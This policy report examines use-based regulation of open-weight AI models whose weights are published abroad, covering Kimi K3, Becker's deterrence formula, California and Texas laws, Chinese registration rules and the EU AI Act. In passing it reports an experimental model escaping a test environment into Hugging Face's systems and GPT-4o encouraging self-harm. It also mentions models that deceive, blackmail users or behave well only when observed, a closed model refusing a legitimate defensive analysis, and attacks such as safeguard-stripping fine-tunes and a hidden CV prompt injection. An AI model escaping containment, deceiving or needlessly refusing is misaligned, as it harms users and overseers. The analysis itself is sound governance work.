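# Regulating the deployment and use of AI models when their weights are published abroad

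## What a government can still control after weights are published abroad

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that it acquires in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the part of a model that captures what it has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change the model. These open-weight models are often called open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves that term for releases that also include materials such as training data and source code.

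Use-based regulation places legal duties or penalties on deploying or using a model, not on developing it or publishing its weights. It matters most to a government when the weights come from another country. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Italian or American lawmakers cannot forbid a Chinese company from publishing weights or recall the files once people have copied them. They can still regulate people and companies in their own territory.

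### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has some control over every user. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can monitor usage, limit the number of requests, detect odd activity, close accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, combine it with other models, build it into an agent with access to tools and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

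*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own machines. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the model's weights, and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

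A government can cut off access to a hosted model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. No government can cut off access to weights that others have already downloaded, which is why the paper advises smaller countries to keep lawfully obtained copies as a fallback.

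Publication also weakens safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Training a model to refuse changes the weights themselves, but a user can undo this by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on chosen examples. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of removing the safeguards from the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

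*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for everyone else to download. Most users therefore never need to remove the safeguards themselves. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which publishes weights itself, co-wrote the framework. The framework rates leaving dangerous material out of the training data as a more durable safeguard, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never had. Even then, a user can supply the missing information through a search tool. The developer also has to take this step before publication, when a foreign government has no say.

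Once the weights are published, the developer's only remaining control is the licence, which may forbid certain uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that it has much effect. They cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work even though Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this.

### From a Chinese developer to a victim

Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, is an example of where another government can still act. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days before the weights came out, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the testers found the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Neither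 government had the power to stop the publication of the weights on the basis of this finding.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government can certainly keep Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and evidently did not consider Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. It may decide differently in future. *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (The News International, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that China's commerce ministry held a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best systems. Such a limit would not affect the Kimi weights already in circulation. Foreign pressure on developers has a poor record so far. Zhipu has continued to publish weights despite being on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

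Developers release weights through download sites. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, an American company, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. A US law could require the company to take a model down, but the order would not reach copies that people had already made or sites in other countries, such as China's ModelScope. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions on an original model also do not reliably carry over to modified versions that others upload.

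A company that builds a product on the weights is much easier to reach. Price is a major reason companies do so. According to Open Source For You, Chinese AI services cost around $0.18 per million tokens (fragments of words), while comparable American frontier models cost roughly $4. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco startup that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing a product on a Moonshot model. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* identifies the product as Composer 2 and the model as Kimi.

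A government can require a company like Anysphere, which has an address, customers and money, to test its product, disclose which model is inside or pay for damage. The EU's AI Act sets duties both for the provider, who puts a system on the market under its own name, and for the deployer, who uses it professionally. A government can also ask companies for information. The two House committees obtained documents and briefings from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash during their seven-month investigation, but still concluded that much of the American use of Chinese models is hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products. A rule about a model's national origin can't be applied until somebody establishes that origin, though a regulator can still judge a product by its behaviour without knowing which model is inside.

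A company that hosts a model can log what its customers do and close their accounts. No company can do this when people run the weights on their own hardware. Gomes points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on consumer machines, where no cloud provider can see how they are used. The largest models are a partial exception. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Most people who want that capacity will have to rent it, and the firm they rent from will at least know who is paying.

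When someone uses a model to commit fraud or break into a computer network, the government where the victim lives has police, courts and a criminal law that mostly applies whatever tool the offender used. It can also help victims defend themselves, and open weights are an advantage here. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Just Security reports that Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. Hugging Face's engineers then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines.

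### Rules on use and rules on release

Rules on release act earlier in this chain and might oblige a developer to test a model before publishing its weights, obtain a licence or keep the weights private. Opponents say such rules target the tool rather than its use. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compares AI to hammers: the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no separate rules for how to make one. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner in another venture capital firm, wrote for the Atlantic Council that regulators and prosecutors should focus on "conduct, not code". Both firms invest in AI and would gain from lighter rules on developers, which is a reason to check their argument but not to reject it.

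A country's rules on releasing weights bind only the developers it governs. If France forbade French companies to publish weights, people in France would download foreign models such as Kimi instead. Gomes thinks restrictions in any single jurisdiction are unlikely to contain the spread of open-weight models.

A country could go further and forbid its residents to run foreign weights. Most large companies would obey. For everyone else, the ban would work like use-based regulation, because officials would have to find the people who run the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls a ban on Chinese open models "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available on the internet, according to Open Source For You. That is too strong if the ban only has to change what large companies do. Officials would also have to decide which models the ban covers.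 Schnapper-Casteras asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or to a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe.

An article in Just Security proposes allowing AI models, whether Chinese or American, onto the market only after they pass tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would bind companies that sell AI products but do little to stop a person from downloading the weights.

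Arguments for use-based regulation make one of two claims, which are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that regulating use is the best tool a single government has left when weights are published abroad. The stronger is that regulating use works well enough that no national or international controls on publishing weights are needed.

The modest claim, that rules on use are the best tool a single government has, can be true even if those rules often fail. If they stopped nine in ten careless companies but only one in a hundred professional criminals, they might still do better than anything else a single government could try. The strong claim also needs evidence about how much harm gets past the rules on use and whether controls on release would do more harm than they prevented. Those controls include ones that several governments adopt together, so the failure of one country's ban is weak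 evidence about whether they would work. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover nearly all of the best models. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, but China could carry out its side if Webster is right about Beijing's powers.

Supporters of the strong claim can appeal to marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere just as easily, stopping one more release adds little safety. It also gives up benefits such as independent research, private processing of sensitive data and the kind of defence that Hugging Face mounted. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for models well below the frontier and recommend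 only light measures for them. But they add that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. The strong claim could therefore hold for one generation of models but not for a later one.

### When a penalty deters

Much of use-based regulation depends on the threat of punishment. That threat is credible only if somebody notices the harm, the authorities can identify and reach the person responsible, and the penalty matters to that person.

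Misuse is easier to detect when a company hosts the model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group was using Anthropic's coding agent on a service that Anthropic could monitor. Nobody can monitor the use of downloaded weights in this way, and the victim is often the first to know of an attack.

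It is also harder to identify who is responsible for a harm. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models tend to be modified and redistributed many times, often across borders, which obscures who is accountable. Anyone who runs a model locally can also remove the watermarks that might connect a fake image to its source. Even a confident identification may not lead to punishment, because an American court has little power over hackers who stay in a country that will not extradite them. Fines also do little to deter a person with no money, unlike a company with revenue and a reputation to protect.

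The economist Gary Becker gave the classic account of deterrence in 1968, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. In its simplest form, a penalty deters when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the offender gains. Becker's own version compares expected utilities, so it allows for offenders who like or dislike risk. For someone indifferent to risk it reduces to the inequality above. The chance *p* is itself a product: the chance that somebody notices the harm, times the chance that the authorities then identify the offender, times the chance that they can then reach and punish that person. *F* is the penalty as the offender feels it.

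The figures in this table are invented. They compare a company that skips a required safety test with an anonymous extortionist who runs a model at home.

| | Company | Anonymous offender |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (*G*) | €2,000,000 | €50,000 |
| Chance that somebody notices | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of identification after that | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of reaching and punishing the offender after that | 80% | 25% |
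| Chance of punishment (*p*) | 40% | 2% |
| Penalty as the offender feels it (*F*) | €10,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Expected penalty (*p* × *F*) | €4,000,000 | €20,000 |

The company runs the test because it stands to lose twice what it would gain. The extortionist goes ahead even though the penalty is twenty times his €50,000 gain, because his expected loss is only €20,000. The penalty would have to exceed €2.5 million to deter him by severity alone, and no court can take more from an offender than he has to lose. Better detective work is more effective than a harsher penalty. If the chance of identification rises from 10% to 30%, the chance of punishment rises to 6% and the expected penalty to €60,000, which is enough to deter him.

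Expected penalties do not always deter companies. If the chance of detection falls from 50% to 20%, the company's expected penalty drops to €1.6 million, which is less than it saves by skipping the test. The formula also leaves out the victim's loss, so an offender who gains €50,000 makes the same calculation whether the damage is €50,000 or €50 million.

A government can also change these numbers through chokepoints, which are intermediaries that many users depend on and that it can regulate, such as app stores, cloud hosts and payment firms. For example, a cloud host raises the chance of identification when it checks its customers' identities, and a payment firm lowers the gain when it refuses to handle the proceeds. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main levers left after publication.

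A government can use cloud hosts to control only people who need to rent their machines, and fewer people need to as the cost of running models falls. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

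## Proposals and laws that regulate use and leave model release free

The American case for regulating use began as an argument against licensing American developers, before Chinese open-weight models were a serious concern. Regulating use also suits foreign weights because it doesn't require the developer's cooperation. China's government, for its own reasons, takes a similar approach, letting companies publish weights while closely supervising the AI services that the Chinese public can use.

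### The American case

In 2023 a white paper, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for developing the most advanced models and ways to enforce them. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, responded that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can make incapable of harm. He argues that a developer required to guarantee safety would have to keep the full model to itself and sell a restricted service. The few people with full access would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments supposed to supervise them. He also doubts that the restriction would hold, since rivals could steal the weights or spend around $100 million to train their own model.

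Howard would instead hold people liable for what they do with a model. He would also require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose the connection, and some connections would need safety checks first. Willison (2024) quotes a later statement of this position, which lists healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure as areas where the law should regulate AI.

Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This is harder to accept now than in 2023, because developers let models act as agents during training and testing. The experimental OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 started from a test environment. If such a test counts as a use of the model, a law on use has to cover what happens inside a developer's laboratory, which Howard wanted to leave unregulated.

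Matt Perault of a16z made the case in more legal terms in January 2025, as state legislatures opened their sessions. He points out that lawmakers never regulated the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who broke the law with them were still liable. Fraud and civil rights violations are likewise illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. Perault thinks governments may need to spend more on enforcing such laws, for example by training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. He opposes requirements that depend on the mathematics used to build a model, because startups, unlike large companies, cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply.

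Although a16z invests in startups, its point about compliance costs may well be right. Its account of history is more selective, because American law controls how companies design and make some products, such as aircraft and medicines, partly because a faulty one can kill many people before a court hears the first case. Perault's examples are mostly consumer harms, for which punishment afterwards makes more sense.

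In February 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use", an essay that proposes sorting uses of AI into tiers, attaching duties to each tier and enforcing those duties at chokepoints. Under such a scheme, a company that screens job applicants has the same duties whether its model comes from Moonshot or OpenAI. The scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose models because their use can shift between tiers within a single conversation. A chatbot that helps with homework can also answer a question about a drug dose, and the company that runs it has to notice the change. When a user runs the model at home, nobody is responsible for noticing, and there may be no chokepoint for enforcement.

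The essay also makes a free-speech argument against regulating models. American courts have given this some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear that this reasoning covers weights, because hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. Even if weights count as speech, courts would apply a more lenient test to a rule aimed at what weights do than to one aimed at the ideas they express.

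Rules on use may also conflict with free speech protections. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026) examines proposals such as banning AI companions for minors or forbidding AI to give expert advice, and concludes that most of them restrict speech because of its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Barthold expects most of the proposals to fail this test. If he is right, an American legislature that gives up control over release can't assume it may regulate whatever the model produces. It has a stronger legal basis for regulating conduct such as fraud, which was illegal before AI.

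### California and Texas

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which regulated developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the bill's two main parts. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If they failed and such a harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages. Such a duty of care burdens developers who publish weights the most, since they cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

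Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by their size rather than their use. He said it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned that smaller, specialised models that the bill did not cover might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security.

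This veto only partly supports the case for use-based regulation. Newsom preferred rules on specific, known risks and had signed more than a dozen such bills in the previous thirty days. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "safety protocols must be adopted". His complaint about small models applies to any release rule based on model size, but it doesn't show that rules on use would catch those models.

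A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which does put duties on developers. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, developers must adopt written plans for managing these risks and report safety incidents, and these duties fall mainly on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 is chiefly a disclosure law, and a developer that meets its duties can still publish weights.

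The threshold already looked doubtful for foreign models when the law passed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below it. But US government testers had found these Chinese models far easier than comparable American ones to hijack (trick into following an outsider's instructions) and to jailbreak (prompt into bypassing their safeguards). California's technology department must report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need updating.

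Texas came closer to regulating only use. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also bans systems meant to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and systems whose sole purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. State and local government may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

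The act is not strictly use-based, because it covers development as well as use. Its definition of a developer includes someone whose system is "given" to people in Texas, which might describe a foreign company that publishes weights for free. Such a company has little risk of liability, because the bans require harmful intent and a defendant is not liable when somebody else uses its system in a forbidden way. For example, Moonshot would not become liable just because a Texan used Kimi to plan a crime.

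The penalties are also mild for companies that cooperate. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he must give a violator sixty days' notice. If the company fixes the problem in that time, shows how it did so and changes its internal policies, he cannot sue. Otherwise a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with further daily fines if the violation continues. The fine in the deterrence formula is therefore zero for a company that can cure its violation in time, so fines give it no reason to comply before it receives notice.

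In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) suggest that the Texas act's broad investigative powers may matter more to companies than its few bans. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's training data, known limitations and safeguards. A Texas company that deploys a downloaded Chinese model may not know what data the model was trained on, but can describe its own tests and monitoring.

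Requiring intent makes the act easy to obey, but it means the act doesn't cover careless harm. Suppose an employer in Texas ranks applicants with a foreign model that marks down older people. Under the act, unequal results are not enough by themselves to prove an intention to discriminate, so the employer is probably safe under this law, though other employment laws may still apply. The act does cover an extortionist who intends harm, but extortion was already a crime and extortionists were already hard to find.

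Congress has not decided whether federal law should override such state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan that would suspend state rules for three years. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models.

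The dispute continued into late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC, a privacy organisation, had argued that only Congress can displace state AI laws. At the end of 2026, the United States has no general federal statute on the use of AI or the release of weights. Federal laws on fraud, hacking and discrimination still apply to people who use AI, as Perault says they should.

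### Registration and labelling in China

China has gone much further in regulating AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Publishing weights does not appear to count as offering such a service, so a Chinese developer can train a model, use it internally and release it to the world without triggering these rules. The developer does need approval to run a popular chatbot on the same weights.

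Providers are responsible for what their services generate. They must respect "core socialist values". When they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots.

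A technical standard issued in February 2024 describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and checks the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000, of which 90% must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. To discourage companies from making a model that refuses everything sensitive, the standard includes another 500 questions on subjects such as Chinese politics and history that the model should answer. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these.

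The CAC reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. Another 105 applications had gone through a simpler local procedure for products that call an already registered model. These products must display the model's name and registration number. This gives Chinese officials a record of which products use which models. The US House committees had no such record in their investigation of Chinese models.

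Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Services must attach visible or audible labels to much of the content they generate and put hidden labels naming the provider in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users when content appears to be synthetic. Before listing an app, app stores must ask the developer whether it generates content and check its labelling documents. The scheme therefore relies on controls both where people obtain a service and where its output reaches an audience. A user who runs downloaded weights can omit the labels, but a large platform may still detect the content if he posts it there.

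The CAC enforces these rules. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included unregistered services and apps that digitally undress people. By June it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and removing over 960,000 pieces of content. These totals are the regulator's own, and they don't show how many illegal services survived. They show that unregistered products were still common almost two years after the Interim Measures took effect, and that officials could remove them in large numbers when they could work through platforms.

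Much of China's approach depends on conditions that democratic governments don't have and mostly don't want. Webster points out that going online in China and reaching a large audience involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so officials can expect to trace someone who uses AI to organise opposition, whichever model they use. Chinese developers also train some political discipline into their models before publishing the weights. This makes release less risky for the Communist Party but doesn't address foreign governments' concerns about hacking.

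Webster also writes that openness spreads Chinese technology around the world, attracts investors and talent, and helps companies that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves. The benefits go partly to China, while many of the risks fall on people abroad whom Chinese rules on services don't protect. The Chinese example therefore supports the modest claim that a government can do a good deal through rules on use. It is poor evidence for the strong claim, because Beijing has kept the power to stop a release and may yet use it.

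### Regulating large developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject use as the main target of regulation for the most advanced systems, though they would keep some rules on particular uses. Their central objection is that some risks begin before anyone uses the finished product. For instance, a model might learn to deceive people during training, and the company that later deploys it usually cannot detect or correct this. The company may itself be the victim, and putting legal duties on the user makes little sense when an AI system blackmails that user.

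Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that use-based rules are a light burden. Their example is HB 1709, an earlier and much broader Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users whenever AI could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. They argue that the bill might have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad, or even one who used a chatbot to draft the job description. Such a rule applies to far more people than a rule on a handful of developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that it would discourage those people from finding new uses for AI.

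Defenders of use-based regulation can answer that the burden depends on how lawmakers write the rule, and point to Texas, which dropped HB 1709 and passed a narrow act in its place. But the burden of that act is light largely because it does not cover carelessness, so it does not show that a legislature can provide broad protection without a heavy burden.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to regulate individual models either. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models such as o1 also do better when given more computing power for each answer, which a limit on training does not measure. Officials would also have to decide whether failed training runs count and how to treat computing power used to generate training data. Companies would have reason to arrange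 their work to stay just under the threshold.

Their alternative is to regulate the large companies that build frontier AI, roughly as American law supervises banks. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would apply to the company's activities as a whole, and could cover how it tests models, guards its technical secrets, screens employees and uses AI internally. Spending is easier for legislators to track than training methods, and a high threshold spares startups, which removes much of Perault's objection. In the United States, only five to ten firms would probably count as frontier developers.

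### When the large developer is abroad

The proposed definition contains no nationality requirement, so Congress could write it to include Moonshot. American officials would then need to use accounts in China to establish whether the company had spent enough to qualify, and send inspectors to its offices to check how it tests models or guards secrets. Beijing is unlikely to let them. A Chinese company that trained a dangerous model cheaply might also stay under the $1 billion threshold.

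The government could still make compliance a condition of doing business in its market. JD Supra notes that SB 53 is not explicitly limited to developers based in California and that the state will probably try to apply it to companies that sell AI products there. That gives the state some leverage over a foreign developer that wants paying customers in California, but much less over one that only publishes weights. Such a developer may have no revenue or property in the state for a court to take, and it may care little about being barred from the market, as Zhipu's continued releases suggest.

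A legislature could shift the duties to domestic companies that build on the foreign model. Most of them would spend far less than $1 billion on AI research, so the legislature would have to lower or drop that threshold. The law would then regulate deployment, which Ball and Ramakrishnan did not want to make the main target.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would still help against some foreign risks. In one of their examples, a developer guards a powerful algorithm badly, and a foreign adversary steals it and uses it to train models. Security rules for domestic companies could prevent this, unlike rules on the use of AI products. The approach also suits an international agreement, since each government would supervise a few large companies on its own territory, where it can inspect offices and impose fines. But a government acting alone against an uncooperative foreign developer has to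 fall back on regulating deployment and use. Their objection is therefore a good argument against the strong claim but leaves the modest claim largely intact.

Those who favour rules on use also reply that testing a model before release would not make it safe. A May article in Fortune (2026) argues that to certify an AI agent in advance, a regulator would have to anticipate every tool it might use and every setting it might work in, including tools that do not exist yet. The article proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead, much as society supervises drivers and doctors. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, also consider hard guarantees from the technology practically impossible. They draw on their experience of building a system of AI agents that estimates what companies are worth, and recommend legislation on foreseeable harms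 and monitoring by the companies involved.

Continuous evaluation works with foreign weights because the company that deploys a model can monitor its own copy. The company can also rely on government testers, who assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability without any power over Moonshot. Government testing partly answers the objection that ordinary users cannot find dangerous properties in a model, since a user such as a bank does not have to find them alone. This answer is weaker if the model behaves well under observation and badly later. Tests before release are still useful even if they are incomplete. Aircraft makers, for example, both certify a design and monitor planes in service.

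Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, takes a more moderate position than Howard or Perault. She argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing it in frontier models, and that frontier developers cannot and should not be expected to manage risk alone. Her position is compatible with duties on developers, and even with some proposals that would allow a release to be blocked in exceptional cases.

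Monitoring by a deployer does not help when the user wants the model to cause harm. Howard suggests instead protecting the things an attacker would need, such as chemical laboratories. If somebody could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, Howard would secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job but thinks it would be far easier than controlling the world's computers. Securing the printers would protect against users of Chinese and American models alike, and the police wouldn't have to identify the user first. It would not protect against an attack that needs only a computer and an internet connection.

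## A European company that deploys a Chinese open-weight model

The EU's AI Act regulates both the use and the release of AI models. Companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, have duties that depend on the purpose. The Act also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. These duties are based on the model itself and apply even if the developer publishes it for free from abroad. Both sets of rules matter when a European company builds a product on Chinese weights.

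Products built on Chinese open-weight models are becoming more common in Europe. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products. EU agencies are also evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Some companies may be using a Chinese model without knowing it. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about "open-source" software that relies heavily on Chinese AI.

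A hypothetical German firm has forty employees and annual revenue of €8 million. It downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3, fine-tunes it on 100,000 past job applications, runs it on rented servers and sells employers a tool that ranks applicants.

### Who has which duties

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus the interface and other software that people need to use it. Moonshot is the provider of the Kimi model and the German firm is the provider of the ranking tool, because each put its product on the market under its own name. The employers who buy the tool are deployers, and so is the firm if it uses the tool to rank its own applicants.

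Hugging Face hosts the weights but is not the model's provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines explain how the Commission intends to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

The Act treats AI for recruitment as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example. A tool falls outside this category if it only performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format, but not if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, as a tool that ranks applicants does. The German firm therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that its tool only advises a human recruiter.

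Before it sells the tool, the firm must identify the risks to applicants and reduce them. It must examine its data for bias, write technical documentation, log the tool's operation, explain the tool's limits to employers and make sure a person can overrule it. It must also show that the tool is accurate and secure. The firm assesses its own compliance for recruitment tools, without approval from an outside body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the tool, correct faults and report serious incidents to the authorities.

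These duties are the same wherever the weights come from, but some are harder to meet when another company trained the model. The firm can check its own 100,000 applications for bias, but it can't inspect the trillions of words on which Moonshot trained the model. It can still test the model for bias, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age or name and comparing their ranks.

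The company needs to test the model's security in a similar way, especially since earlier Chinese models were easy to hijack. For example, an applicant could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to rank him first. The model would read the instruction, but a recruiter would never see it.

Open weights make compliance easier in one respect, because the German firm's copy of Kimi K3 stays the same until the firm replaces it. A company that relies on a hosted model may find that the developer has changed it overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and that earlier test results no longer apply.

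Article 25 of the Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers on the information and technical help it needs from them. The Act exempts suppliers of free open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A firm that has only accepted a licence on a download site has no such agreement, and Moonshot has little reason to negotiate one with a company of forty people. This duty may be one of the hardest to meet for European companies that build on published weights.

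Employers have lighter duties. They must follow the firm's instructions, put a competent person in charge of overseeing the tool, watch for problems and keep the logs for at least six months. They must also tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system to help decide about them. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision. The employer needs evidence beyond the language model's own explanation, because the model can produce a plausible reason for a ranking that may not be what determined it.

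For most breaches by providers and deployers, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The table shows the maximum fine for the example, and also for an employer with a turnover of €2 billion.

| | Role | Main duties | Who can fine it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, respect copyright and, for the most advanced models, reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
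| German firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Test, document and monitor the tool | National authority | €240,000 |
| Large employer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Oversee the tool, keep logs and inform applicants | National authority | €60 million |

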